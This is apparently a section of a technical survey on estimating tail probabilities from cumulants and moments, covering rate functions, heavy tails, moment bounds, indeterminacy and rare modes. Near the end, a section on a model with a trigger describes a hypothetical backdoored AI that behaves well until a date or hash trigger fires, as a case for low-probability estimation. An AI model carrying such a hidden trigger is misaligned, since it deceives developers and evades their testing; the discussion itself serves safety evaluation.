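It is much harder to get a rigorous guarantee from a few cumulants than a usable estimate. One theorem in Döring and colleagues' survey assumes bounds on the cumulants only up to order s + 2, uses the exponent from a truncated K(t), and covers z up to about √s/5. Reaching z = 3.16 would require bounds on the first 248 cumulants, and the theorem's constants would still allow an error many times larger than the estimate.

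### The rate function

Large-deviation theory describes thresholds at a fixed multiple of the mean through a rate function. Let K₁(t) be the cumulant generating function of one term and a the threshold for the average. The rate function I(a) is the largest value of t·a − K₁(t) over all t, and for a above the mean

(1/n)·log P(average > a) → −I(a) as n grows.

Most authors now use "Cramér's theorem" to mean this limit, as *A note on large deviations in life insurance* remarks, although it comes from a different theorem in the same 1938 article. For exponential waiting times, I(a) = a − 1 − log a, which is 0.307 at twice the mean and 0.901 at three times the mean.

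The rate function is exact about the exponent, yet e^(−nI) can be a poor estimate of the probability. In the gamma example it gives 0.046 at x = 20 and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ at x = 30, which are too high by factors of 9 and 17. Cramér's original result includes the missing prefactor. In the notation of the saddlepoint section, its leading part is

e^(−nI)/(t·√(2πK″(t))),

the same as φ(w)/u there.

The prefactor comes from undoing the tilt, which leaves most of the tail probability in a strip of width about 1/t above the threshold. The tilted density there is about 1/√(2πK″(t)), and the prefactor is roughly the strip's width times this density. At x = 30, the strip is 1.5 wide and the tilted standard deviation, √K″(t), is 9.5, so the prefactor is 0.063.

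K″(t) grows like n, so the prefactor shrinks like 1/√n. The prefactor moves further from 1, but its logarithm becomes negligible compared with nI. The table shows this at twice the mean.

| Number of waiting times | Error of −nI as an estimate of log P | True probability overestimated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 1.4% | 79 |

The normal approximation behaves similarly for moderate deviations. *Sharp moderate and large deviations for sample quantiles* (2023) restates Cramér's result as a bound of order (1 + z³)/√n on the logarithm of the ratio between the true and normal tails. This bound is small compared with z²/2 when z is large but well below √n. The normal tail therefore gives nearly the right logarithm, even where the probability itself is wrong by a factor that grows without limit.

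e^(−nI) still works as an upper bound on the true probability. For positive t, e^(t(X − x)) is above 1 whenever X > x, so its average, e^(K(t) − tx), is at least P(X > x). Minimizing this average over positive t gives e^(−nI). The bound is not guaranteed if K(t) is truncated.

### When one large term causes the event

All of this requires K(t) to be finite for some positive t. In the gamma example, a total above 30 usually comes from all ten waiting times being longer than usual, averaging about 3. The chance that any single wait exceeds 21, enough to lift an otherwise average total above 30, is 7.6 × 10⁻⁹, about a thousandth of P(X > 30).

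Heavy-tailed terms behave differently. *Large Deviation Probabilities for Sums of Random Variables* (2022) dates the study of their sums to the 1960s and names Linnik, A. Nagaev and S. Nagaev. Their results imply that, far enough out,

P(sum > x) ≈ n · P(one term > x).

*Precise large deviations through a uniform Tauberian theorem* (2024) explains the "big-jump principle" for subexponential distributions, a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. Under this principle, the sum is large because its largest term is large, and the other terms hardly matter.

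The sum of ten independent Student t variables with five degrees of freedom has skewness 0 and excess kurtosis 0.6. The sum of five exponential waiting times minus five others has the same values, so every four-cumulant formula gives the same tail probability for both. At z = 6.32, the one-term formula gives 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ for the Student t sum. The true probability is at least about half of this, because the other nine terms are as likely to raise the total as to lower it. For the difference of waiting times, the true probability is 8.4 × 10⁻⁷, at least about five times smaller. At ten standard deviations, the two tails differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

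The normal tail still holds near the centre. Suppose the tail of one term falls like e^(−y^α) with α between 0 and 1, so that all its cumulants are finite but K(t) is infinite for every positive t. Ignoring constants, the probability of reaching z through many small increases has an exponent of about −z²/2, and the probability of reaching it through one large term has an exponent of about −(z√n)^α. The two exponents are equal when z is of order n^(α/(4 − 2α)), and beyond that a single large term is the more likely way to reach z.

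| α | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One term takes over at z of order | n^(1/10) | n^(1/6) | n^(1/4) | n^(3/10) |

The skewness correction starts to matter at n^(1/6), so it is useful only if α exceeds 1/2. For heavier tails, a single large term dominates the tail probability before the correction matters. The kurtosis correction is likewise useful only if α exceeds 2/3. Döring and colleagues also note the threshold at α = 1/2, and they prove that the normal tail with its corrections holds up to a distance of the order given in the table.

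If the tail of one term of the sum falls like a power y^(−b), with b above 2, the changeover comes much sooner, at z near √((b − 2)·log n) for large n. *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables* (2023) studies this changeover for a borderline case, where the tail probability has both a normal part and a one-big-jump part.

### The methods compared

The table collects the estimates for the gamma example. The methods marked "K(t)" use the whole function.

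| Method | Input | P(X > 20) | Error | P(X > 30) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 cumulants | 0.00078 | −84% | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 56,000 times too low |
| Gram–Charlier | 4 cumulants | 0.0048 | −3.5% | 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 850 times too low |
| Edgeworth | 4 cumulants | 0.0055 | +11% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 160 times too low |
| Cramér–Petrov series | 4 cumulants | 0.0018 | −64% | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 35 billion times too low |
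| Cornish–Fisher, solved for the probability | 4 cumulants | 0.0050 | +1% | 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ | +9% |
| Truncated K(t), Lugannani–Rice | 4 cumulants | 0.0047 | −5% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 times too low |
| Rate function alone | K(t) | 0.046 | 9 times too high | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 17 times too high |
| Rate function with prefactor | K(t) | 0.0059 | +17% | 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ | +8% |
| Robinson | K(t) | 0.0054 | +8% | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | +5% |
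| Barndorff-Nielsen | K(t) | 0.0050 | +0.09% | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | +0.14% |
| Lugannani–Rice | K(t) | 0.0050 | +0.04% | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | +0.07% |
| Exact | | 0.0050 | | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | |

Four cumulants are not enough to determine whether the terms are heavy-tailed, so a user should find this out before choosing a method. If the terms are heavy-tailed and the threshold lies beyond the changeover, the user should estimate the probability from the tail of a single term. If K(t) is known and finite around the saddlepoint, the Lugannani–Rice formula is the best choice at any depth in the tail.

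If only four cumulants are available, the first two terms of Cramér's exponent are a quick test of depth. In terms of the skewness and excess kurtosis of the whole sum, they are

γ1·z³/6 and (γ2 − 3γ1²)·z⁴/24.

When the skewness and kurtosis terms are both below about 0.1 in size, even the normal tail is usually adequate. When only the kurtosis term is that small, the Edgeworth polynomial may fail, but the truncated K(t) and Cornish–Fisher should still work. In the gamma example, the two terms are 3.3 and −2.5 at x = 20, and 27 and −40 at x = 30. These are all much larger than 0.1 in size, so the good Cornish–Fisher results there are partly luck.

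Beyond that depth, the estimate from the truncated K(t) is a reasonable guess if K(t) stays convex up to its saddlepoint. Comparing it with the Cornish–Fisher estimate gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. At z = 6.32, the two estimates differ by a factor of 2.7 for the gamma variable and about 18 for the difference of waiting times.

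## What moments determine about a tail

The formulas compared so far all assume something about X beyond its first few cumulants, usually that X or a tilted version of it is close to normal. Without such an assumption, the cumulants only determine a range of possible tail probabilities. This range is easier to work out from moments, and switching to them loses no information because the first r cumulants determine the first r moments, and vice versa.

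### Cantelli's inequality

Let X have mean 0 and variance 1. For any positive z, Cantelli's inequality gives

P(X ≥ z) ≤ 1/(1 + z²)

The proof uses the parabola (1 + zx)²/(1 + z²)², which is never negative and is at least 1 whenever x ≥ z. Its average over X is therefore at least P(X ≥ z). That average is (1 + z²)/(1 + z²)², which simplifies to the bound, 1/(1 + z²).

No tighter bound follows from the mean and variance alone. If X equals z with probability 1/(1 + z²) and −1/z otherwise, it has mean 0 and variance 1, and P(X ≥ z) equals the bound. At z = 7 the bound is 0.02, whereas a standard normal variable exceeds 7 with probability 1.3 × 10⁻¹².

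Bertsimas and Popescu (1999), in *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory*, trace Cantelli's inequality back at least to an exercise in a 1937 textbook by Uspensky. They use it to show how much the central limit theorem depends on independence. If the terms of a sum have the same mean and variance and are uncorrelated but not independent, the standardised sum can reach Cantelli's bound, however many terms there are.

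### Using more moments

With 2p moments, the square of a polynomial Q of degree p can replace the parabola. If Q(z) = 1 and Q(x)² ≥ 1 for all x > z, then P(X ≥ z) is at most the average of Q(X)², which depends only on the first 2p moments.

The best Q makes this average as small as possible. Write Q = c_0·P_0 + … + c_p·P_p, where the P_k are polynomials that are orthogonal under the distribution of X and scaled so that each P_k(X)² averages to 1. The average of Q(X)² is then the sum of the c_k². Sodin (2019), in *The classical moment problem*, shows with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that its smallest value, given Q(z) = 1, is one divided by the sum of the P_k(z)². If X has the same first 2p moments as a standard normal variable, P_k is He_k/√(k!), and so

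P(X ≥ z) ≤ 1/(He_0(z)²/0! + He_1(z)²/1! + … + He_p(z)²/p!)

This holds when z is larger than every root of He_p. All the roots of the best Q then lie below z, so Q² keeps rising beyond z. The bound is again the best possible, because a distribution on p + 1 points, with z as the largest, attains it. For p = 1 it is Cantelli's inequality.

At z = 7 it gives:

| Moments shared with the normal | Largest possible P(X ≥ 7) |
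|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 20 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 34 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Normal tail | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² |

A variable can share 34 moments with the normal distribution and still have a tail nine times as large. With 36 moments, the largest root of He_18 exceeds 7, so the formula no longer applies.

The Chebyshev–Markov–Stieltjes inequalities cover thresholds closer to the centre, where the extremal distribution has points on both sides of z. P(X ≥ z) cannot exceed the total weight of the points at or above z, and P(X > z) cannot be less than the total weight of those strictly above z. According to Bertsimas and Popescu, Chebyshev stated the problem and its solution without proof in 1874, and his student Markov solved it ten years later in his doctoral thesis. *The Christoffel-Darboux Kernel* (2008) and *One more proof of the Erdős–Turán inequality*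 (2009) give a short modern proof. It uses a polynomial that equals 0 at these points on one side of z and 1 at the others, and whose derivative is 0 at every one of them except z. Counting the roots of the derivative shows that the polynomial cannot cross the step from 0 to 1 anywhere else.

For the gamma example, the Laguerre polynomials replace the Hermite polynomials:

| Known | Bound at x = 20 | Bound at x = 30 |
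|---|---|---|
| 2 moments | 0.091 | 0.024 |
| 3 moments, and X is never negative | 0.060 | 0.0099 |
| 4 moments | 0.030 | 0.0017 |
| 6 moments | 0.026 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Exact probability | 0.0050 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

At x = 30 the four-moment bound is 235 times the true probability, while the truncated K(t) is off by a factor of 2.5. The third moment helps only because X cannot be negative. A polynomial of odd degree falls below zero on one side, so it cannot bound a probability from above on the whole line.

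### The assumption behind an expansion

Suppose that X has the same first four moments as a standard normal variable. Its skewness and excess kurtosis are zero, so the Gram–Charlier, Edgeworth, Cornish–Fisher and truncated-K(t) methods all reduce to the normal tail, which is 1.3 × 10⁻¹² at z = 7. But the true tail probability at that point could be anything from zero to 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ with the same four moments.

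Both ends of that range are possible. A variable that equals −√3 or √3 with probability 1/6 each, and 0 otherwise, has the right four moments and never exceeds 1.74. The following distribution also has them and reaches the upper end:

| Value | −1.136 | 0.844 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.4289 | 0.5703 | 0.00083 |

An expansion gives one value from this range by assuming that the higher cumulants are small. For the distribution in the table, the fifth cumulant is 13.4 and the sixth is 84. Both would become small in a standardised sum of many independent copies, so the assumption is reasonable there. For a single variable of unknown origin, the first four cumulants provide no evidence that the higher ones are small.

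A smooth density is not enough, although statisticians often call this a smoothness assumption. Multiplying the three-point variable by √0.99 and adding independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 keeps the first four cumulants equal to those of a standard normal variable, because the cumulants of the two parts add. The resulting density is positive everywhere and has derivatives of every order, yet the variable exceeds 6.7 with probability 8.3 × 10⁻⁴, about 80 million times the normal value.

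### Computing the bounds

The closed formula covers one threshold and an even number of moments. For other cases, a computer can search for the best polynomial. Given moments M_0 = 1, M_1, …, M_k and a threshold a, the task is to choose coefficients y_0, …, y_k that minimise

y_0·M_0 + y_1·M_1 + … + y_k·M_k

subject to g(x) = y_0 + y_1·x + … + y_k·x^k being at least 1 for x ≥ a and at least 0 elsewhere. The objective is the average of g(X), so any permitted g gives a valid upper bound. Except in certain borderline cases, the smallest one equals the largest tail probability that the moments allow.

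The difficulty is that there is a constraint for every real x. Bertsimas and Popescu handle these constraints by using the fact that a polynomial in one variable that is nowhere negative is a sum of squares. Such a polynomial can be written as e′Ae, where e is the vector (1, x, x², …) and A is a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Comparing coefficients gives linear equations that connect A to the y_r. For a half-line such as x ≥ a, replacing x by a + t² turns the constraint into one on the whole line. The result is a semidefinite program, which has a linear objective over positive semidefinite matrices and which standard solvers can solve efficiently. The journal version, Bertsimas and Popescu (2005), extends the approach to several variables and to regions described by polynomial inequalities.

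The method can easily include other facts about X, such as its largest possible value. For vectors, Bertsimas and Popescu prove that computing the best bound from moments of third or higher order is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient algorithm. Even with one variable, rounding errors become a problem when there are many moments, because high moments can be very large. The twentieth moment of a standard normal variable is about 650 million.

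### "Moments determine the tail"

In *Moments Determine the Tail of a Distribution (But Not Much Else)*, Lindsay and Basak (2000) find that a finite set of moments constrains the centre of a distribution very little but its tail much more tightly.

Their bound applies to any two distribution functions F and G with the same first 2p moments:

|F(x) − G(x)| ≤ 1/(v′M⁻¹v)

Here v is the vector (1, x, …, x^p), and M is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j, counting from zero, is the moment of order i + j. The denominator is the same sum of squared orthogonal polynomials as before, so the fraction is the weight that the extremal distribution puts on the point x. The Chebyshev–Markov–Stieltjes inequalities confine both F(x) and G(x) to an interval whose length is that weight.

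For the first four moments of the normal distribution, the bound simplifies to 2/(z⁴ + 3):

| z | Bound on the difference | Normal tail | Bound ÷ normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.023 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.0077 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 240 |
| 7 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 650 million |

The second column supports the title, but the last column shows why the title's claim doesn't help with rare events. Moments determine the tail to within a small absolute error, but the relative error they allow grows without limit as z increases. This happens for every distribution with an unbounded upper tail, not only the normal, because the bound falls like z^(−2p) and the tail of any distribution with a finite moment of order 2p falls faster.

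The other half of the title is better supported. A distribution can match 60 moments of the normal distribution and still have P(X ≤ 0) = 0.61 instead of 0.5, and reducing the largest possible gap to 0.01 takes nearly 8,000 moments. Portnoy (2014), in *Exact Probability Bounds under Moment-matching Restrictions*, corrects Lindsay and Basak's implication that some distribution always attains the largest gap. Portnoy shows that, at the centre, a distribution attains it when the number of matched even moments is even, and that this distribution is supported on the roots of a Hermite polynomial. When the number is odd, distributions can only approach the largest gap, by moving a vanishing amount of probability out to infinity. The limit is the largest gap for one fewer even moment.

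Chao and Liang (1994), in *Moments do not determine tail*, study which moments are finite. They construct variables with only a few finite moments, although the density repeatedly drops below every power of 1/x. The number of finite moments therefore does not show how fast the density falls at every point.

### Distributions that share every moment

Perhaps an infinite list of moments would settle the tail. For some distributions even that is not enough. The best-known example is the log-normal distribution, the distribution of e^Y when Y is standard normal. Its density is

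f(x) = e^(−(log x)²/2)/(x·√(2π)) for x > 0

In 1963 Christopher Heyde showed that all the densities

f_ε(x) = f(x)·[1 + ε·sin(2π·log x)], with ε between −1 and 1,

have the same moments. The contribution of the sine term to the k-th moment is ε times the integral of x^k·f(x)·sin(2π·log x). Substituting x = e^(y+k) turns the integral into

(e^(k²/2)/√(2π)) ∫ e^(−y²/2)·sin(2π(y + k)) dy

For whole k, sin(2π(y + k)) equals sin(2πy), which is an odd function of y, so the integral is zero.

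The tails do differ. At the threshold e⁴, about 54.6, which is 24.5 standard deviations above the mean:

| ε | −1 | 0 (log-normal) | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X > e⁴) | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

The largest and smallest values differ by a factor of 2.8, and farther out the factor can be arbitrarily large. Sodin describes a wider family, in which any bounded function of log x with period 1 can modify the density in a similar way. A discrete distribution that takes the values e^m for integers m, with probabilities proportional to e^(−m²/2), also has these moments. Its tail probability is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ just below e⁴, about four times the log-normal value, and 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ just above e⁴, about 1/21 of the log-normal value.

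No method based on the moments of X can distinguish these distributions, however many moments it uses. Working with log X avoids the problem for the log-normal, because log X is normal and its moments determine its distribution.

### The Carleman and Krein conditions

A distribution is determinate if no other distribution has the same moments, and indeterminate otherwise. Lin (2017), in *Recent Developments on the Moment Problem*, surveys the conditions that one can check in practice. Carleman's condition, from 1926, uses the even moments m_2k. If the series

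m_2^(−1/2) + m_4^(−1/4) + m_6^(−1/6) + …

has an infinite sum, the distribution is determinate. The moments must not grow too fast. For a standard normal variable the terms shrink only like 1/√k, so the sum is infinite. For the log-normal, m_2k = e^(2k²), the terms are e^(−k), and the sum is 0.58. A finite sum alone doesn't prove indeterminacy, because some determinate distributions also violate the condition.

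Krein's condition, from 1945, works in the other direction. Suppose that X has a positive density f on the whole line and that all its moments are finite. If the integral of

−log f(x)/(1 + x²)

over the line is finite, the distribution is indeterminate. For variables that are never negative, −log f(x²) replaces −log f(x), and the integral runs over positive x. In the log-normal case, −log f(x²) grows only like 2(log x)², so the integral is finite. For a normal density, −log f(x) grows like x²/2 and the integral is infinite.

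Distributions with lighter tails than the log-normal can also be indeterminate. In 1988 Christian Berg proved that the cube of a normal variable is indeterminate. Its density falls off like exp(−|x|^(2/3)/2), apart from a power of x, and |x|^(2/3)/(1 + x²) has a finite integral. Berg also showed that, for a normal variable X, |X|^α is determinate exactly when α is at most 4, so the absolute value of the cube is determinate although the cube is not. A one-sided distribution can have a heavier tail than a two-sided one and still be determined by its moments. For densities that fall off like exp(−|x|^β), the threshold is β = 1/2 on the half-line and β = 1 for symmetric densities on the whole line. Lin and Stoyanov (2025) give more conditions on the density's tail in *New Sufficient Conditions for Moment-determinacy via the Probability Density Tails*.

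These conditions also affect whether a sequence of approximations converges. Fréchet and Shohat proved in 1931 that if every moment of a sequence of distributions converges to the matching moment of a determinate distribution, the distributions converge to it too. Markov used moments this way to prove a central limit theorem. If a distribution is indeterminate, a sequence whose moments converge to its moments may not converge to it. Novi Inverardi and Tagliani (2026), in *An analogue Fréchet-Shohat moments convergence theorem for indeterminate moment problems*, prove a substitute theorem for variables with densities. Their theorem also requires the entropies of the distributions to converge to the largest entropy of any distribution with the limiting moments.

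Even when moments determine the limiting distribution, convergence to it may be slow. Lin quotes a 1980 result of Klebanov and Mkrtchyan on two distributions that share their first 2n moments. The Lévy distance between their distribution functions, which is an absolute measure, is at most a constant times log(1 + C)/C^(1/4), where C is the sum of the first n − 1 terms of Carleman's series. For the normal distribution, C grows like √n, so this bound shrinks only like log(n)/n^(1/8).

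Indeterminacy cannot arise when K(t) is finite on an open interval around zero, a condition the saddlepoint method usually assumes. Sodin's proof extends the characteristic function to a complex strip around the real axis, where it is analytic. The moments fix all its derivatives at zero, and these determine an analytic function on the whole strip, so the moments determine the characteristic function and therefore the distribution. The gamma variable is therefore determinate, as is any variable whose tails both decay exponentially.

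If a variable is never negative, all its moments together determine its tail under a weaker condition, namely that the average of e^(c√X) is finite for some positive c. Hardy proved this in 1917–18, and Lin remarks that the result went unnoticed for about a century. The condition holds for a waiting time with P(X > x) = e^(−√x), so its moments determine its tail, even though K(t) is infinite for every positive t and therefore no saddlepoint exists for any threshold above the mean.

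## Rare modes that barely change the cumulants

The distributions that reached the bounds in the last section took only a few separate values, but a more ordinary distribution can cause the same problem. Suppose a standard normal variable has 8 added to it with probability one in a million. The values near 8 form a rare mode, a separate cluster of outcomes with very small total probability. They account for nearly all of the probability above 7 but barely change the first four cumulants.

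### A normal variable with a rare jump

Let X = Z + 8B, where Z is standard normal and B is an independent variable that equals 1 with probability p = 10⁻⁶ and 0 otherwise. Cumulants add, and Z has none above the second, so for r ≥ 3 the r-th cumulant of X is 8^r times that of B. The cumulant generating function of B is log(1 + p(e^t − 1)), which for small p is nearly p(e^t − 1). Every derivative of p(e^t − 1) at zero equals p, so

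κ_r ≈ p·8^r for r ≥ 3.

| r | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ_r | 0.0005 | 0.004 | 0.033 | 0.26 | 2.1 | 17 |

The variance is 1.00006. A natural point at which to call the mode visible is where κ_r reaches 1, the size of the variance. For a mode d standard deviations from the mean, p·d^r = 1 at

r = log(1/p)/log d,

which is 6.6 here, so the seventh cumulant is the first to exceed 1. For a mode at 4 standard deviations the answer is 10, and for one at 20 it is 4.6. Making the mode at 8 a thousand times rarer also raises it to 10.

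### Four cumulants compared with all of them

The exact probability is

P(X > 7) = p·P(Z > −1) + (1 − p)·P(Z > 7) = 8.4 × 10⁻⁷,

and the second term contributes only about 10⁻¹² of it.

| Method | Estimate of P(X > 7) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 660,000 times too low |
| Edgeworth, 4 cumulants | 1.8 × 10⁻¹² | 460,000 times too low |
| Cornish–Fisher, 4 cumulants, solved for the probability | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² | 440,000 times too low |
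| Truncated K(t), 4 cumulants | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² | 440,000 times too low |
| Lugannani–Rice, full K(t) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 times too high |

The Cornish–Fisher and truncated-K(t) estimates agree to within 2%. For the gamma variable and the difference of waiting times, the gap between them was a rough guide to their error. Here their agreement does not indicate that they are accurate, because both assume that the higher cumulants are small. The full K(t) gives the right order of magnitude, so the missing information is in the cumulants that the other methods omit.

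Adding cumulants one at a time is a poor way to recover it. If we expand about the standard normal density, the k-th Gram–Charlier coefficient is exactly p·8^k/k!, and the series converges. Its partial sums are:

| Highest order kept | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1.8 × 10⁻¹² | 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

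The match at order 12 is a coincidence. Near order 64 the partial sums swing between roughly −1 and 1, and they settle to within 10% of the true value only after about 140 terms. The power series for K(t) doesn't help either, because it converges only for t up to 1.77 and the saddlepoint for x = 7 is at t = 1.80.

Even the full K(t) is unreliable between the modes:

| Threshold | Exact | Lugannani–Rice | Error |
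|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 62 times too high |
| 7 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 times too high |
| 9 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 times too low |

The formula fails here because the tilted distribution splits into two clusters. At x = 7, its mean is 7, but it puts 35% of its weight around 1.8 and 65% around 9.8, leaving very little near 7.

Summing many independent terms usually fixes this problem, but not if the mode becomes rarer as the number of terms grows. *Condensation Transition in Entropy-Constrained Probability Spaces* (2026) analyses a sum of K terms in which the number of terms in the rare mode approaches a Poisson variable with a fixed mean, so the sum keeps separate peaks for zero rare terms, one rare term and so on. The value of interest lies between the first two peaks, where the saddlepoint evaluation becomes less accurate as K increases.

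### Finding the mode by sampling

Discovering the mode by estimating κ4 from random draws would take millions of draws. For normal data, the standard error of the sample excess kurtosis is √(24/N), which equals 0.004 when N is 1.4 million. It takes 5.7 million draws for κ4 to be two standard errors from zero.

Finding the mode directly takes a similar number of draws. Three million draws have a 95% chance of including at least one jump. A single value above 7 would be enough to show that the mode exists, because a million purely normal draws have only about a one-in-a-million chance of containing one.

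Both methods depend on the same few draws near 8. Each of these draws adds roughly He_4(8)/N = 3,715/N to the sample excess kurtosis, while the contributions of the other draws average to zero. A sample with no draws near 8 therefore has an excess kurtosis near zero, whatever the true κ4.

Estimating a higher cumulant is no more reliable a way to detect the mode than counting jumps. For normal data the r-th sample cumulant has a standard error of about √(r!/N), which for r = 6 falls to 0.26, the true κ6, at 10,000 draws, so that many draws might seem nearly enough. But 99% of samples of that size contain no jump, and their sixth cumulants scatter around zero. In the other 1% the sixth cumulant is usually about 20. The jumps contribute about p·8^(2r)/N to the variance of the estimate, so its relative standard error is at least about 1/√(Np), the same as for counting jumps. The empirical K(t)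 that Fasiolo and colleagues compute from simulated values has the same limitation, since it does not reflect the mode when the sample contains no jump.

### Two modes of equal weight

Common modes can also cause large errors. *Asymptotic accuracy of the saddlepoint approximation for maximum likelihood estimation* (Goodman, 2020) considers an equal mixture of two normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and the same standard deviation s. At 0, halfway between the means, the saddlepoint is t = 0, so Daniels's formula reduces to the normal approximation. Lowering the density between the peaks has little effect on the mean and variance, so for s = 0.2 the formula gives a density of 0.39, while the true density is 7.4 × 10⁻⁶.

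The error can reverse a conclusion. Suppose we observe the value 0 and want to know which s, up to 0.5, makes this most likely. The true answer is 0.5, since wider peaks put more density in the trough, but the saddlepoint formula gives the smallest s available. Goodman also considers sums of n copies, which have a trough at zero when n is odd and a narrow peak there when n is even. The saddlepoint formula reproduces neither. He doubts that any general-purpose approximation based on moments could handle bimodality well.

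Hermite series have a different problem with such a distribution. Blinnikov and Moessner describe the Gram–Charlier series as a Fourier expansion of the ratio between the true density and the normal one. A Fourier series builds a sharp peak from waves, which leave ripples elsewhere until enough terms cancel them. For s = 0.2 the series converges, but its density at the centre of the trough is 0.30 with four cumulants, −0.03 with ten and −0.26 with twenty.

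The full K(t) works well again beyond the outer mode. The probability of exceeding 1.5 is 0.0031, and the Lugannani–Rice estimate is 3% too high. The four-cumulant Edgeworth estimate is 0.084, which is worse than the 0.071 from a plain normal curve. The truncated K(t) has no saddlepoint at 1.5 because the excess kurtosis is negative.

### A model with a trigger

Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) describes an AI system that might have a rare mode of this kind. Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center, a research group that looks for ways to estimate low probabilities from a model's internal structure. In his example, a trained model silently checks on every input whether 2032 has arrived. The model behaves exactly as its developers want unless the check comes out positive, in which case it does something completely different.

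Let X be a score for how harmful the output is, and let B = 1 when the trigger is present. On inputs from before 2032, the model is wrong about the year perhaps one time in a million. Someone who knew the first four cumulants of the score exactly would estimate the probability of a score above 7 at 2 × 10⁻¹², while the true value is 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. Hilton's concern is that even such a small probability can rise sharply when the inputs change, because most inputs may contain the trigger once the year really is 2032.

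Testers could try to produce the trigger by changing the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit. A trigger based on a cryptographic hash function would be harder to produce. A hash function turns an input into random-looking bits, and it is quick to compute but hard to run backwards. If the trigger is an input whose hash starts with 100 zeros, testers can't expect to find one by trial and error, but if they notice this condition in the model, they can estimate its probability as 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Estimating a trigger's probability can therefore be much easier than finding an example of it.

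### Splitting by a suspected cause

If the trigger is known, the simplest remedy is to treat the two cases separately:

P(X > 7) = P(B = 1)·P(X > 7 | B = 1) + P(B = 0)·P(X > 7 | B = 0)

Each conditional distribution here is normal, so its mean and variance determine it. Martin's indirect method for credit portfolios similarly applies the saddlepoint formula separately for each state of the economy.

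The split has to be close to the real cause. Suppose the suspected cause is a feature that appears in 1% of inputs, including every input with the trigger. Among those inputs, the jump has probability 10⁻⁴ and the excess kurtosis rises to 0.4. The four-cumulant Edgeworth formula estimates the conditional probability as 7 × 10⁻¹¹, but the true value is 8.4 × 10⁻⁵. The same partial knowledge helps sampling far more, because drawing only inputs with the feature produces a jump about once in 10,000 draws instead of once in a million. A feature unrelated to the trigger helps neither method, because the jump is just as rare on both sides of the split.

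### Fitting a mixture

Someone who suspects a second mode but does not know its cause can assume a mixture and fit it to the cumulants. If we assume that X has one rare mode with the same width as the main one, κ4/κ3 gives the distance between them, 8, and κ3/8³ gives the rare mode's probability, 10⁻⁶. The fitted mixture gives the correct P(X > 7), although every expansion based on the same first four cumulants failed.

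The answer depends on the assumed form. A variable that jumps by 4 with probability 4 × 10⁻⁶ and by 12 with probability 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ has almost the same κ3 and κ4 as X, and a small adjustment to its normal part makes the mean and variance match too. Yet it exceeds 7 with probability 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 5.5 times smaller than the probability for X. The two could be told apart by the fifth cumulant, which is 0.041 for this variable and 0.033 for X. The fit also needs very accurate cumulants. Estimating κ3 to within 10% by sampling would take over two billion draws, while 100 million are enough to estimate p directly with the same accuracy. Fitting a mixture to such a rare mode therefore makes sense only when the cumulants are calculated rather than estimated from samples.

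Nuclear physicists have tried this remedy on real data with a more common second mode. The STAR experiment counts the protons that emerge when gold nuclei collide. At the lowest energy in its first scan, the third and fourth cumulants were unexpectedly large. *Large proton cumulants from the superposition of ordinary multiplicity distributions* (2018) explains them with two classes of collision, which might reflect two phases of nuclear matter. In the fitted model, most collisions produce about 40 protons on average, and 0.33% belong to a second class with an average of about 25. *Mapping the Phases of Quantum Chromodynamics with Beam Energy Scan* (2019) derives the factorial cumulants of this mixture from those of a variable like B. From the third order onward, they are roughly

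C_n ≈ (−1)^n·α·N̄^n,

where α is the weight of the second class and N̄, about 15, is the difference between the two averages. They alternate in sign and grow about fifteenfold from one order to the next.

Bzdak and Koch (2018), in *Mapping the QCD phase diagram with statistics friendly distributions*, propose using this pattern to test the model by fitting the two components to the first four factorial cumulants and comparing the fit's predictions with the higher ones. They simulated samples of 144,393 collisions, the number that STAR had recorded, and found relative errors of 14% for the fifth factorial cumulant and 42% for the eighth. They call such distributions "statistics friendly" and remark that the second mode can be tiny if it is far enough away. But their samples contain nearly 480 collisions from the second class. If that class had a weight of one in a million, most samples of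 this size would contain no collisions from it, and the high cumulants would be useless however far away the mode was.

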